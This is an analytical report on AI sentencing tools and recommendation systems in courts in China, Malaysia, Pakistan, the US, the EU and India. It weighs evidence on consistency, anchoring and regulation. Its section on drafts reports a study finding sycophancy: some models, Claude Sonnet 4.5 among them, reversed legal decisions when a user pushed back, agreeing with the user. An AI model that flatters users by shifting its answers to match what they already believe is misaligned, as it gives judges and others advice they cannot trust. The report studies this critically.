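Courts often said nothing about the cases that parties cited. In 65% of the first group, the court did not respond to a party's Guiding Case, although the rules require a response. When courts did respond, they followed the cited case only 24 times out of 98. In the second group, 85% of courts appeared to ignore the party's similar cases or request for a search.

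These figures show that the rules are weaker in practice than on paper, but similar cases may still have considerable influence. A court may search, follow what it finds and record this only in the internal file. Xu also cites research showing that judges who rely on Guiding Cases leave them unnamed many times more often than they cite them.

Appeals do little to enforce the Guiding Cases. Xu found no appeal court that had expressly overturned a decision for failing to follow one, although many English-language scholars describe these cases as binding in practice because a judge who ignores one risks losing on appeal. Some appeal courts did order a new trial because the lower court had not conducted a search. One judge wrote that a decision of the court directly above had "weak, latent binding force". Judges may therefore pay more attention to the local court that hears their appeals than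 to a national example, which would again promote agreement within regions more than between them.

Even when judges find the same case, they may disagree about what it means. In Guiding Case No. 24, a car hit an elderly pedestrian whose weak bones contributed 25% to the injuries, but the court did not reduce the compensation. Some later courts treated the case as a narrow rule about one type of car insurance. Others distinguished natural aging from diseases such as dementia and heart conditions. In some later cases, courts cut compensation by as much as 80% to 90% because of the victim's health.

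Some of these reductions may be justified, since the victims' conditions differed, but they show why a past case is a less precise benchmark than a number. A judge who is told that similar burglars received 24 months knows how far a 36-month sentence departs from that. But to use the injured pedestrian's case as a benchmark, a judge must first decide whether a man with heart disease is in a similar position.

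### Anchoring and blame in Shanghai

Wu and Lin's fieldwork and data from Shanghai's prosecution service provide the most direct evidence on how people use a sentencing system. Their main findings concern prosecutors, who recommend sentences to the judge when a defendant accepts guilt in return for leniency. These plea cases make up 87% of criminal cases in China.

Judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. The 10-point difference could mean the system helped prosecutors predict what judges would do. But prosecutors may have used it more often in simple cases, where judges would have agreed with them anyway. Judges can also consult the 206 system, so in some cases prosecutors and judges may both have moved toward the same number.

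Judges can also agree with prosecutors without being consistent with each other. Suppose prosecutors recommend 18 months for a type of theft in one district and 30 months for the same type in another, and judges accept every recommendation. The acceptance rate is 100%, but sentences in the two districts still differ by a year.

In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the system's figure first struggled greatly to move away from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. This fits the earlier experiments on anchoring. It also means the system can influence a judge who never uses it. Suppose a prosecutor would have requested 36 months but sees a recommendation of 24 and requests 30 instead. A judge who favors 30 months and moves halfway toward the prosecutor's request would now give 30 months instead of 33.

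The system also lets officials blame the algorithm or its developer when a sentence turns out to be wrong. Wu and Lin worry that this will undermine reforms meant to hold judges and prosecutors responsible for their decisions.

The defense can't easily correct a mistaken recommendation. Prosecutors may show a defendant the predicted sentence while negotiating a plea, but defense lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that anyone is using it.

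### Claims of consistency

Chinese courts have promoted these systems as a way to make judgments more uniform, but the published evidence mostly concerns speed. Jianfeng Xu and his colleagues report that the country's digital court systems reduced judges' clerical work by more than 30% and made trials over 20% more efficient. They also list 65 indicators for evaluating such systems, including storage capacity, response time and data accuracy, but none measures whether similar cases get similar outcomes.

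Independent researchers have not supplied the missing evidence. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, write that AI makes judgments faster and more consistent, but their own data come from surveys and interviews about public attitudes to legal technology. Wu and Lin write that the 206 system appears to increase consistency in sentencing, but the only figures they give to support its benefits are the acceptance rates and a 23% reduction in case processing time. None of these works compares the spread of sentences before and after a court adopted a system.

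Because courts adopted the systems at different times, researchers should be able to check whether the spread narrowed more in courts that had just adopted one than in courts that had not. Missing judgments in the public database make this difficult. Lu Xu cites estimates that it contained up to 70% of judgments in certain years or regions, but coverage fell below 10% in some areas of law from around 2021.

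Missing judgments can make sentencing look more consistent than it is. If five judges give sentences of 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, the variance is 72. If their courts don't publish the longest and shortest sentences, the published ones have a variance of only 24. To avoid this error, researchers would need the courts' internal records, or a sample of cases in which publication did not depend on the outcome.

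### Shenzhen's language-model system

The newest systems can draft judgments as well as find cases. In June 2024, courts in the southern city of Shenzhen launched one based on language models. It analyzes the facts and legal issues, finds similar judgments and drafts the reasoning for the new judgment, according to Newsgd, a news site in the same province. It now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, according to Zheng in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*.

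Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Assuming a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year, the time available per case fell from about four hours to 2.7. Some of that reduction is harmless if the software takes over routine work. But judges may have less time to notice that a draft has misread the evidence or relied on the wrong earlier cases.

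*In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (AsiaNews, 2026) reports that the court's April 2026 guidelines prohibit using AI to issue rulings or final decisions and leave responsibility with the judge. Under those rules, the AI draft remains optional. The published caseload figures don't show how often judges change the draft's result, or whether judges who use it agree more with one another.

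By spring 2026, 23 courts across 11 provinces were using the system, and officials planned to extend it to dozens more cities. AsiaNews warns that the lack of uniform national standards could increase regional inequality, because few places have as many technology companies and trained staff as Shenzhen. Funding rules add to the problem. Jianfeng Xu and his colleagues explain that the Supreme People's Court and local courts must spend their funds separately, so courts generally build and manage their own systems.

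Uneven adoption can create differences in sentences as well as in speed. Suppose two cities both give an average of 24 months for a certain crime. One adopts a system that recommends 18 months, and its judges give that advice a weight of 0.3. Their average falls to 22.2 months, while the other city's stays at 24. The judges in the first city may agree with one another more than before, but the two cities' averages now differ by 1.8 months.

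A shared national model could limit this effect. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that Shenzhen's system is built on the Supreme People's Court's AI model, though the city added its own research and development. But courts that use the same model could still receive different recommendations if they connect it to different collections of local cases.

### Local pressure and control from above

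The case for these systems is stronger in China than it would be in a country with independent courts and small regional differences in sentencing. Sentences for similar crimes, especially minor ones, differ considerably between Chinese regions. Local interests have also influenced judges. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes courts long vulnerable to political and economic pressure, which led to many corruption scandals. A national benchmark could make favors to local companies or officials harder to hide, because the judgments would stand out from those in similar cases.

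Alerts may also leave judges more freedom than the system they replaced, because only unusual judgments are reviewed. Judges used to need their superiors' approval before issuing any judgment. According to The Diplomat, the Supreme People's Court abolished this requirement because it invited improper interference, but then worried that unsupervised judges would decide similar cases differently.

However, software that helps court leaders find corrupt judgments can also help them find politically inconvenient ones. Papagianneas examined supervision platforms in Jiangxi Province and the city of Yibin and concluded that they let court leaders identify cases for intervention more systematically. These leaders are Communist Party members and consider politics in sensitive cases. If they change a result for political reasons, they create the kind of disparity the system is supposed to prevent.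 Papagianneas relied mainly on official reports about model projects, so the study shows what the platforms were designed to do, not how often leaders intervene.

Luo reports that judges in one Jiangsu court used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe a platform that drafts judgments. Luo also reports that some judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for earlier cases to support it. This could create the feedback loop described earlier, in which agreement with a benchmark looks like evidence for the benchmark.

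Poor matches make this more worrying. Judges told The Diplomat's contributors that the software often suggested cases that weren't similar enough to be useful, and Yuan had the same experience with a Shanghai system. A judge can easily ignore a bad match when suggestions are truly optional, but if the match triggers an alert, the judge may have to defend a correct decision against irrelevant cases.

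Experienced judges also saw little need for the software, while newer judges were willing to learn from it. If that pattern is common, the software would make newer judges' sentences more alike but leave differences among experienced judges largely unchanged. It could also widen the gap between the two groups if experienced judges' sentences are far from the benchmark.

### The sentencing tool in Sabah and Sarawak

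Malaysia's tool is closer to a plain recommendation. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, introduced it in February 2020 to make sentencing more consistent. At first it covered only drug possession and rape, according to The Star (2020). In *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the chief judge of the two states told Liew that the courts chose these offenses because plenty of data existed, and that judges remain free to reject the recommendation.

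The chief judge listed the tool's inputs as employment status, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. Several of these have no obvious connection to the seriousness of a drug offense. If earlier judges gave unemployed people longer sentences, a model trained on those sentences could recommend longer terms for unemployed people in every court. Judges who followed it would become more consistent with one another while repeating an unwarranted disparity.

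In July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would extend the tool to lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia, where most of the population lives. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) lists the inputs there as age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs. The recommended range still comes from past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. A shared benchmark could therefore bring sentences across the regions closer together by moving the peninsula's judges toward the sentencing habits of those two states.

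Judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the tool's recommendation in a third of cases, according to an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. This suggests that they didn't feel obliged to. But as the earlier examples showed, we can't tell from an adherence rate alone how much the tool changed their sentences.

In one of the first cases, the defense lawyer Hamid Ismail argued that using AI in sentencing violated the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment, as SoyaCincau (2020) reported. The magistrate used the tool anyway and sentenced his client to 12 months, two more than the tool recommended. In another case that day, the same magistrate followed a recommendation of nine months. Ismail was expected to take his argument to the High Court.

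By April 2022, the federal authorities were completing a nationwide trial of the tool. In *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (The Star, 2022), Ismail said he was uneasy about how soon courts had started using it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a case in which the first court imposed a heavier sentence than the tool recommended and an appeal court then reduced it without explaining why. Neither the defendant nor later judges can therefore tell how much weight the recommendation deserved.

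## Can a language model serve as the benchmark?

A language model such as GPT, Gemini or Claude can suggest a sentence for any case a judge describes in words, even if the court has too few similar cases to calculate an average. But its suggestions can make judges' sentences more consistent only if the model gives roughly the same answer whenever someone asks about the same case, and judges use those suggestions. Researchers have studied the models' consistency much more than their effect on judges.

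### Language models and 123 retired judges

A University of Haifa study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude proposed with those that 123 retired judges chose in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models in three standard ways: with no examples, with a few examples, and with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

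A small spread is useful only if the model also recommends longer sentences for more serious cases. A model that recommended five years for everyone would be perfectly consistent, and two cases are too few to rule out a milder version of this problem. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study from the same university, offers some reassurance because it uses real cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. They were also similar across repeated runs of the same model and across different models, so courts using different products might still show their judges similar figures. However, the models might do less well on new cases if their training data included some of those judgments.

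### Why the judges' average is a weak standard

The researchers who tested the retired judges compared the models with the judges' average because nobody knows the correct sentence. A model that comes closer to this average than the judges do is not necessarily closer to "any plausible ground truth", although the researchers argue that it is.

Suppose three judges give sentences of 12, 24 and 36 months. These sentences are on average 8 months from their mean of 24. A model that always recommends 18 months is 6 months from that mean, so it passes the test. Whether it is more accurate than the judges depends on what the correct sentence is.

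| Correct sentence (months) | Judges' average squared error | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 240 | 36 |
| 24 | 96 | 36 |
| 36 | 240 | 324 |

The model does better than the judges if the correct sentence is below 29 months, and worse if it is above. Averaging cancels out the judges' individual quirks but keeps any mistake they share. If they had all learned from the same overly lenient appeal decisions, as may have happened in Victoria before *Dalgliesh*, a model could match their average and be just as lenient.

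A benchmark close to the average sentence is still useful for consistency, because it narrows the spread without changing the typical sentence much. But not every test has found the models so close to human decisions. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compares Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the human decisions in 150 parole cases. The models matched those decisions only 56% to 68% of the time and consistently favored rehabilitation. Judges who relied heavily on such recommendations would probably favor it more too.

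### Precedent and sympathy

A model can also differ from judges in which facts affect its answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in an international war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seems and whether the lower court's decision agrees with precedent.

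Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges had followed precedent less closely and responded to the defendant's character. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o behaved much like law students who had taken the same test. The researchers tried to make it decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

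In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a further experiment on choice of law, the question of which state's or country's law governs a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

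These results seem to favor the models, since an appeal should not depend on how likable the defendant is. Posner and Saran are less sure. If experienced judges judge better than students, a model that decides like a student may lack something judges have learned, such as when a strict reading of the rules would be unjust. The experiments can't settle who is right, because they only show how judges and models differ.

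The law often allows judges to consider a defendant's remorse, health or family at sentencing. A model that gave these facts too little weight would produce a consistent benchmark, but it would reduce sentencing differences that the law permits. An appeal in one war crimes case is poor evidence that models would do this when recommending sentences.

Personal facts that should make no difference can affect a model's recommendations. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analyzes 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, mainly in scenarios where the context made sexual orientation prominent. Adding general legal instructions to the prompt reduced the gap but did not remove it. Judges who followed such recommendations could become more consistent while spreading an unwarranted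 disparity, as with Malaysia's sentencing tool.

### Asking about the same case twice

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built a set of 500 hard legal questions from real cases. When they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same question several times, each model sometimes changed its answer about which party should win. This happened even with the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, set to zero.

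In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested newer models on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The appeal judges had disagreed in every case, so there was no obvious right answer. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, reading the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side before naming a winner.

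Suttle and Lillis randomly assigned the advocates to the parties, so each advocate should have won half the time if argument quality made no difference. Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The researchers then took one pair of advocates and reversed the order in which the judge read the two sides. Depending on the model, this changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time.

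A separate test indicates roughly how often two runs of the same model would disagree. The models decided the cases repeatedly without reading any arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time. If its unusual answers were spread evenly over all the cases, two runs would disagree about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). If they all came from a few cases in which the model was evenly split, two runs would disagree 3% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results of this calculation for five of the models.

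| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate wins | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Two identical runs disagree (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 7–13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 11% | 8–15% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% | 24% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 58% | 28–40% |

The figures are for the versions with more reasoning, except for GPT-5 nano. The last two columns for Gemini come from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters for almost all the models. But they compare the share of changed results with the share of unusual answers, and the share of unusual answers understates how often two runs disagree. Order clearly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but ordinary variation between runs could explain all the changes for Gemini.

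A model that is hard to persuade may still be a bad judge. The quality of the advocates affected GPT-5 nano, a small model running with minimal reasoning, less than it affected any other model, but reversing the order changed its decision about as often as if it were deciding by coin toss. It probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

A good judge should respond to good legal arguments, and the judges in the experiment did to some extent. Advocates won slightly more often after reading a summary of the arguments from the real case. These judges were all models, so we can't tell from the experiment whether human judges are harder to persuade. Still, a benchmark that depends on the quality of the arguments could introduce a new disparity. Two people who committed the same burglary might get different recommendations because one had a better lawyer.

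Answers were much more stable in the Haifa studies, probably because the models were recommending sentence lengths. Suttle and Lillis chose cases that had divided appeal judges and asked models to pick the winner, so a slight change in a model's assessment could reverse the result. The same slight change might move a recommended sentence only from 24 months to 25. Models are therefore likely to be more consistent as a benchmark for sentence lengths than for close yes-or-no decisions.

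### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment with a language model in real courts took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, it searches 129,235 Pakistani judgments and laws, adds the ten best-matching passages to the prompt, and cites them so the judge can check the answer. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country, into three groups.

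| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in a judge's work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Access alone had little effect on the judges' habits. Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had access but only general training.

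Court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who were in the first wave of targeted training, in early 2024. In the median district, where the share was about 20%, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, and the evidence that they fell at all is weak. These appeals went to other judges in the same district courts. Results from the higher courts will take years.

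The rise in resolved cases is surprisingly large given how little the judges used JudgeGPT. If it came entirely from the fifth of judges who were trained, each of them resolved almost a third more cases. The average participant decided 115 cases a month, so each trained judge would have resolved about 36 more while opening JudgeGPT roughly once or twice a week. Part of the rise may therefore have another cause.

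In the chat logs, judges rarely used JudgeGPT as a benchmark. In nearly 60% of prompts, they asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over more of the work, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little guidance on its content. Targeted training shifted use toward summarizing and improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer.

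### What the Pakistani data could show about consistency

Mehmood and colleagues did not measure whether judges decided similar cases more consistently. Their main court outcomes are district totals, and a district could resolve more cases with fewer appeals even if its judges' sentences became less consistent.

The researchers collected about 4,000 judgments that participants had written before and after the training. Judges with access to JudgeGPT produced more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, but their judgments were about as long and as readable as before. When the researchers had GPT compare each judge's earlier and later judgments, it rated the later one better about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with GPT's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other.

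The same judgments could provide a first test of consistency. Researchers could take a common type of case, such as bail applications in theft cases, and check whether outcomes became more alike among judges with JudgeGPT than among the control group. They would have to compare outcomes rather than wording, because two judges can copy the same AI-written paragraph on bail law and then reach opposite decisions.

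The sample is small for this purpose. Fewer than three judgments per judge is too few to estimate how severe any one judge is. At that rate, the control group would have contributed fewer than 500 judgments across all case types and both periods. Judges also submitted the judgments as part of the course, so they may have picked ones they were proud of.

Researchers could use the chat logs to find judges who asked about the same legal issue and compare the answers they received. If the answers differed, JudgeGPT was not giving the judges a common benchmark, even though they were all using the same tool.

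### A draft instead of a number

A draft judgment, like those that Shenzhen's system writes, gives the judge reasons as well as an outcome, which makes it harder to reject than a number. A judge who prefers 30 months to a recommended 24 only has to write a different figure, but a judge who disagrees with a draft's outcome also has to replace its reasoning. This extra work discourages departures, as do the meetings that Chinese judges face when they depart from a Guiding Case.

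Reasons can also help a judge find mistakes. A judge can notice that a draft cites someone else's burglary conviction, but couldn't see that error in a bare recommendation of 24 months. But good reasons are weak evidence that the outcome is right. In his lecture, Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment also wrote arguments for both sides of every case, so a model that drafts a convincing judgment for one party could often have drafted one for the other.

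A chatbot's answer may also depend on what the judge already thinks. One judge might ask why a burglar needs to go to prison, and another whether probation would be enough. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar by having models decide a case without any arguments and then giving them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its original decision in 11% of trials when it received the facts and the argument as a new question, and in 55% when it received the same argument as a reply to its own decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely switched in either setup, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

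A small extension of the earlier formula shows what this does to consistency. Suppose a model would recommend 24 months if asked neutrally, but the judge's wording pulls its answer some share of the way, s, toward the sentence the judge already prefers:

advice = 24 + s × (own view − 24)

The gap between any two judges then shrinks to 1 − w × (1 − s) times its original size. If s is 0.5, a judge who favors 36 months receives a recommendation of 30, and one who favors 12 receives 18. For three judges who favor 12, 24 and 36 months, the variance starts at 96 and changes as follows.

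| Pull of the judge's wording (s) | Variance if w = 0.3 | Variance if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 35 |
| 1 | 96 | 96 |

If judges give drafts more weight than numbers, perhaps 0.8 instead of 0.3, drafts could make them far more consistent, but only if all the judges receive the same draft. When s is 1, each judge gets back the sentence they already had in mind, with reasons attached. This is close to what happened in the fifth of Pakistani prompts where the judge had already decided the conclusion. A system that drafts from the case file before the judge types anything would avoid this problem, but the judge would see the draft before forming an independent view.

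## How should an optional recommendation be designed, governed and tested?

Courts and lawmakers have tried to keep advice optional by warning judges about its limits, letting them override it, or banning some kinds of it. These rules mainly protect defendants and the judge's authority. Few address consistency, and some make it harder for advice to reduce variation in decisions.

### The warnings in Wisconsin

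In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court issued the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing, *State v. Loomis*. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The sentencing judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and Loomis scored high on every scale. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores.

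Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures, partly because the developer kept the tool's formula secret, so he could not check it. The opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw), upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the tool. A judge may consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting the conditions of supervision. The judge may not use the scores to decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

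Every report with COMPAS scores must now carry a written warning with five cautions:

- The developer has refused to disclose how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The developer built it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

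The limits are hard to apply. Diverting a low-risk offender from prison is a decision about whether that person goes to prison, so the permitted use overlaps with the forbidden one. A concurring justice tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them. But judges themselves may be unable to tell which they have done. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Yet most participants in the German dice experiment also said the number they had thrown was irrelevant, and it still affected the sentences they gave.

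If Loomis's judge was right, the scores could not have made the sentence more consistent with anyone else's, because they did not change it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court eased its worries about COMPAS by invoking the judge's discretion, but did not reduce the harm the tool could do. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) points out that the court required warnings about problems with COMPAS but not the access a defendant would need to test whether those problems affected his score. According to a second concurring opinion, the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet they refused a brief from its developer.

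### Do the warnings change decisions?

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail in fifty past cases, for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

According to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. A yes-or-no decision can stay the same when the estimated risk changes. Participants also got no better at identifying the people who went on to reoffend.

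The results were much the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language or added that machine predictions are not very accurate. The warnings also didn't change decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start instead of deciding without it first. Only a much stronger treatment, which combined feedback, payment for correct answers and striking graphical warnings, clearly made participants follow the advice less often. Unfortunately, they followed it less when it was closer to the truth.

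The participants were not judges. Judges may already know the information in the warnings, or may take them more seriously because the state's highest court requires them. Warnings can also work better in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments on medical decisions that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI.

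Reducing the influence of advice makes sentences less consistent, though. In the example of three judges who favor 12, 24 and 36 months and see a benchmark of 24, a warning that lowers the weight they give the benchmark from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the variance of their sentences from 47 to 61. That is worthwhile if the benchmark is badly wrong, but a good warning would make judges reject bad advice and keep following good advice. The Wisconsin warning can't do this, because it contains the same general cautions in every case.

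### The European power to override

The European Union's AI Act regulates the tool's design instead of relying on a warning from a court. Because of possible bias, errors and opacity, the Act treats AI as high-risk if courts use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular case (*Recital 61*). The European Commission cites systems that draft judgments as an example.

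The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, or "automation bias". The Wisconsin experiment gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since participants adjusted their estimates but made the same decisions. Article 14 also doesn't limit the consequences of an override for the person who makes it, so a court could let judges reject the advice but require them to defend each rejection to a superior.

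These duties do not yet apply to court tools. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists a further deadline of August 2, 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

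Calling a recommendation non-binding does not exempt it from high-risk classification under the EU AI Act. The European Commission issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation in May 2026. In a commentary on them, the legal site datenrecht.ch explains that having a human decision-maker does not change a system's classification, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

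The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes an exception for some systems that don't significantly affect the outcome of a decision. Complaix, a compliance vendor, lists among them tools that detect patterns in decisions without influencing the human assessment. A program that studies a court's old judgments might qualify. A deviation alert that prompts a judge to reconsider a draft probably would not, because its purpose is to influence the judge. The same is true of any benchmark that makes judges more consistent.

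### India's proposed bans

India's Supreme Court has proposed banning such advice. It published draft regulations on June 3, 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*, after fake judgments written by AI turned up in legal proceedings. Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* reports that the draft prohibits AI from deciding cases or bail and from judging whether witnesses are credible. TelecomLive's *Supreme Court moves to ringfence justice from AI risks* reports that the ban also covers sentencing.

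The draft rules would let courts use AI for legal research, drafting, translation and transcription, but not to predict the outcome of a dispute, according to TelecomLive's *SC's draft rules allow AI in courts, bar it in decision-making*. The line between research and prediction may be hard to draw. Finding 40 similar burglary cases is research, but a search tool that also displays their average sentence gives the judge much the same number as a program that predicts the sentence.

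The draft would take effect in the Supreme Court, and in each state-level High Court and the courts below it, on dates chosen by their respective chief justices, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *AI in the Judiciary*. Until then, local policies may differ. Kerala already bars its lower courts from using generative AI to draft judgments or predict outcomes, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025). Gujarat goes further by barring its courts from using AI in their reasoning or to assess evidence, and violations can lead to disciplinary sanctions, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*.

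A ban prevents judges from over-relying on a recommended sentence, but it also rules out any consistency the recommendation might have added. Brazil relies more on supervision. According to LiveLaw, it uses a national platform, Sinapses, to control and audit the AI in its courts. A central body running such a platform could also check whether courts with the same tool were deciding similar cases more consistently.

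### Timing, form and source

A court that allows recommendations has to decide when judges see them. Showing the advice after a provisional decision limits anchoring and records what the judge would have done without it. The court can then calculate how far each judge moved toward the recommendation (the weight of advice). However, a busy bail court may not have time for the extra step, and judges could enter a careless first decision because they know they can change it. A court could reduce the burden by asking for provisional decisions in only a random tenth of cases. Even these will gradually stop showing an unaided view, because judges remember the recommendations from earlier cases.

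The advice can be a single number or a range. A single number narrows the spread of sentences more. Suppose the three judges see a range of 18 to 30 months instead of a benchmark of 24, and the two outside it move 30% of the way to its nearest edge. They give 13.8, 24 and 34.2 months, with a variance of 69, compared with 47 under the benchmark. But the range puts no pressure on a judge who has a good reason for 20 months or 28, so it suits offenses in which cases differ in ways the database doesn't record. It also avoids suggesting that 24 months is exactly right. However, if the court recalculates the range every year from the middle half of recent sentences, judges who move toward it will make it narrower the next year, even if nobody has learned anything new about burglary.

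A national benchmark can bring courts closer together, while a local one leaves the gap between them in place. Showing both lets judges choose the one closer to their own view, which can leave their sentences further apart than showing only the national one. Suppose the local average is 18 months and the national average is 24. If a judge who favors 12 months moves 30% of the way toward the local average, and one who favors 36 moves 30% of the way toward the national average, their sentences end up 18.6 months apart. If both had moved 30% of the way toward the national average, the gap would have been 16.8 months.

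Risk scores need local data for a different reason. A score is a prediction, and a formula that works nationally may overestimate reoffending in a county with good treatment programs. This is why the *Loomis* warning mentions the lack of a Wisconsin study. A court system could therefore check its risk scores locally but use one national policy for turning a given risk into a recommendation.

### The price of departing

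Requiring judges to give reasons for departing from a recommendation helps appeal courts and shows the tool's designers what the tool leaves out. It also makes following the recommendation easier than departing from it. Suppose five judges would give the same burglar 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months, that 24 is correct, and that the recommendation influences them only because departing from it means writing a page of reasons. Each judge then adopts the recommended sentence if it is close enough to the one they prefer.

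| Largest difference a judge accepts to avoid the work | Judges who depart from a benchmark of 24 | Variance | Average squared error if the benchmark is wrongly 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 of 5 | 72 | 72 |
| 6 months | 2 of 5 | 58 | 94 |
| 12 months | 0 of 5 | 0 | 122 |

Making it harder for judges to depart from a good benchmark makes their sentences more alike, but if it becomes too hard, the advice is no longer optional in practice. If the benchmark is mistaken, making departures harder increases the error and can even make sentences less consistent. Suppose the benchmark is 12 months and judges follow it when it is within 6 months of the sentence they favor. The judge who favors 18 months then gives 12, while the three harshest judges still depart, and the variance rises from 72 to 92.

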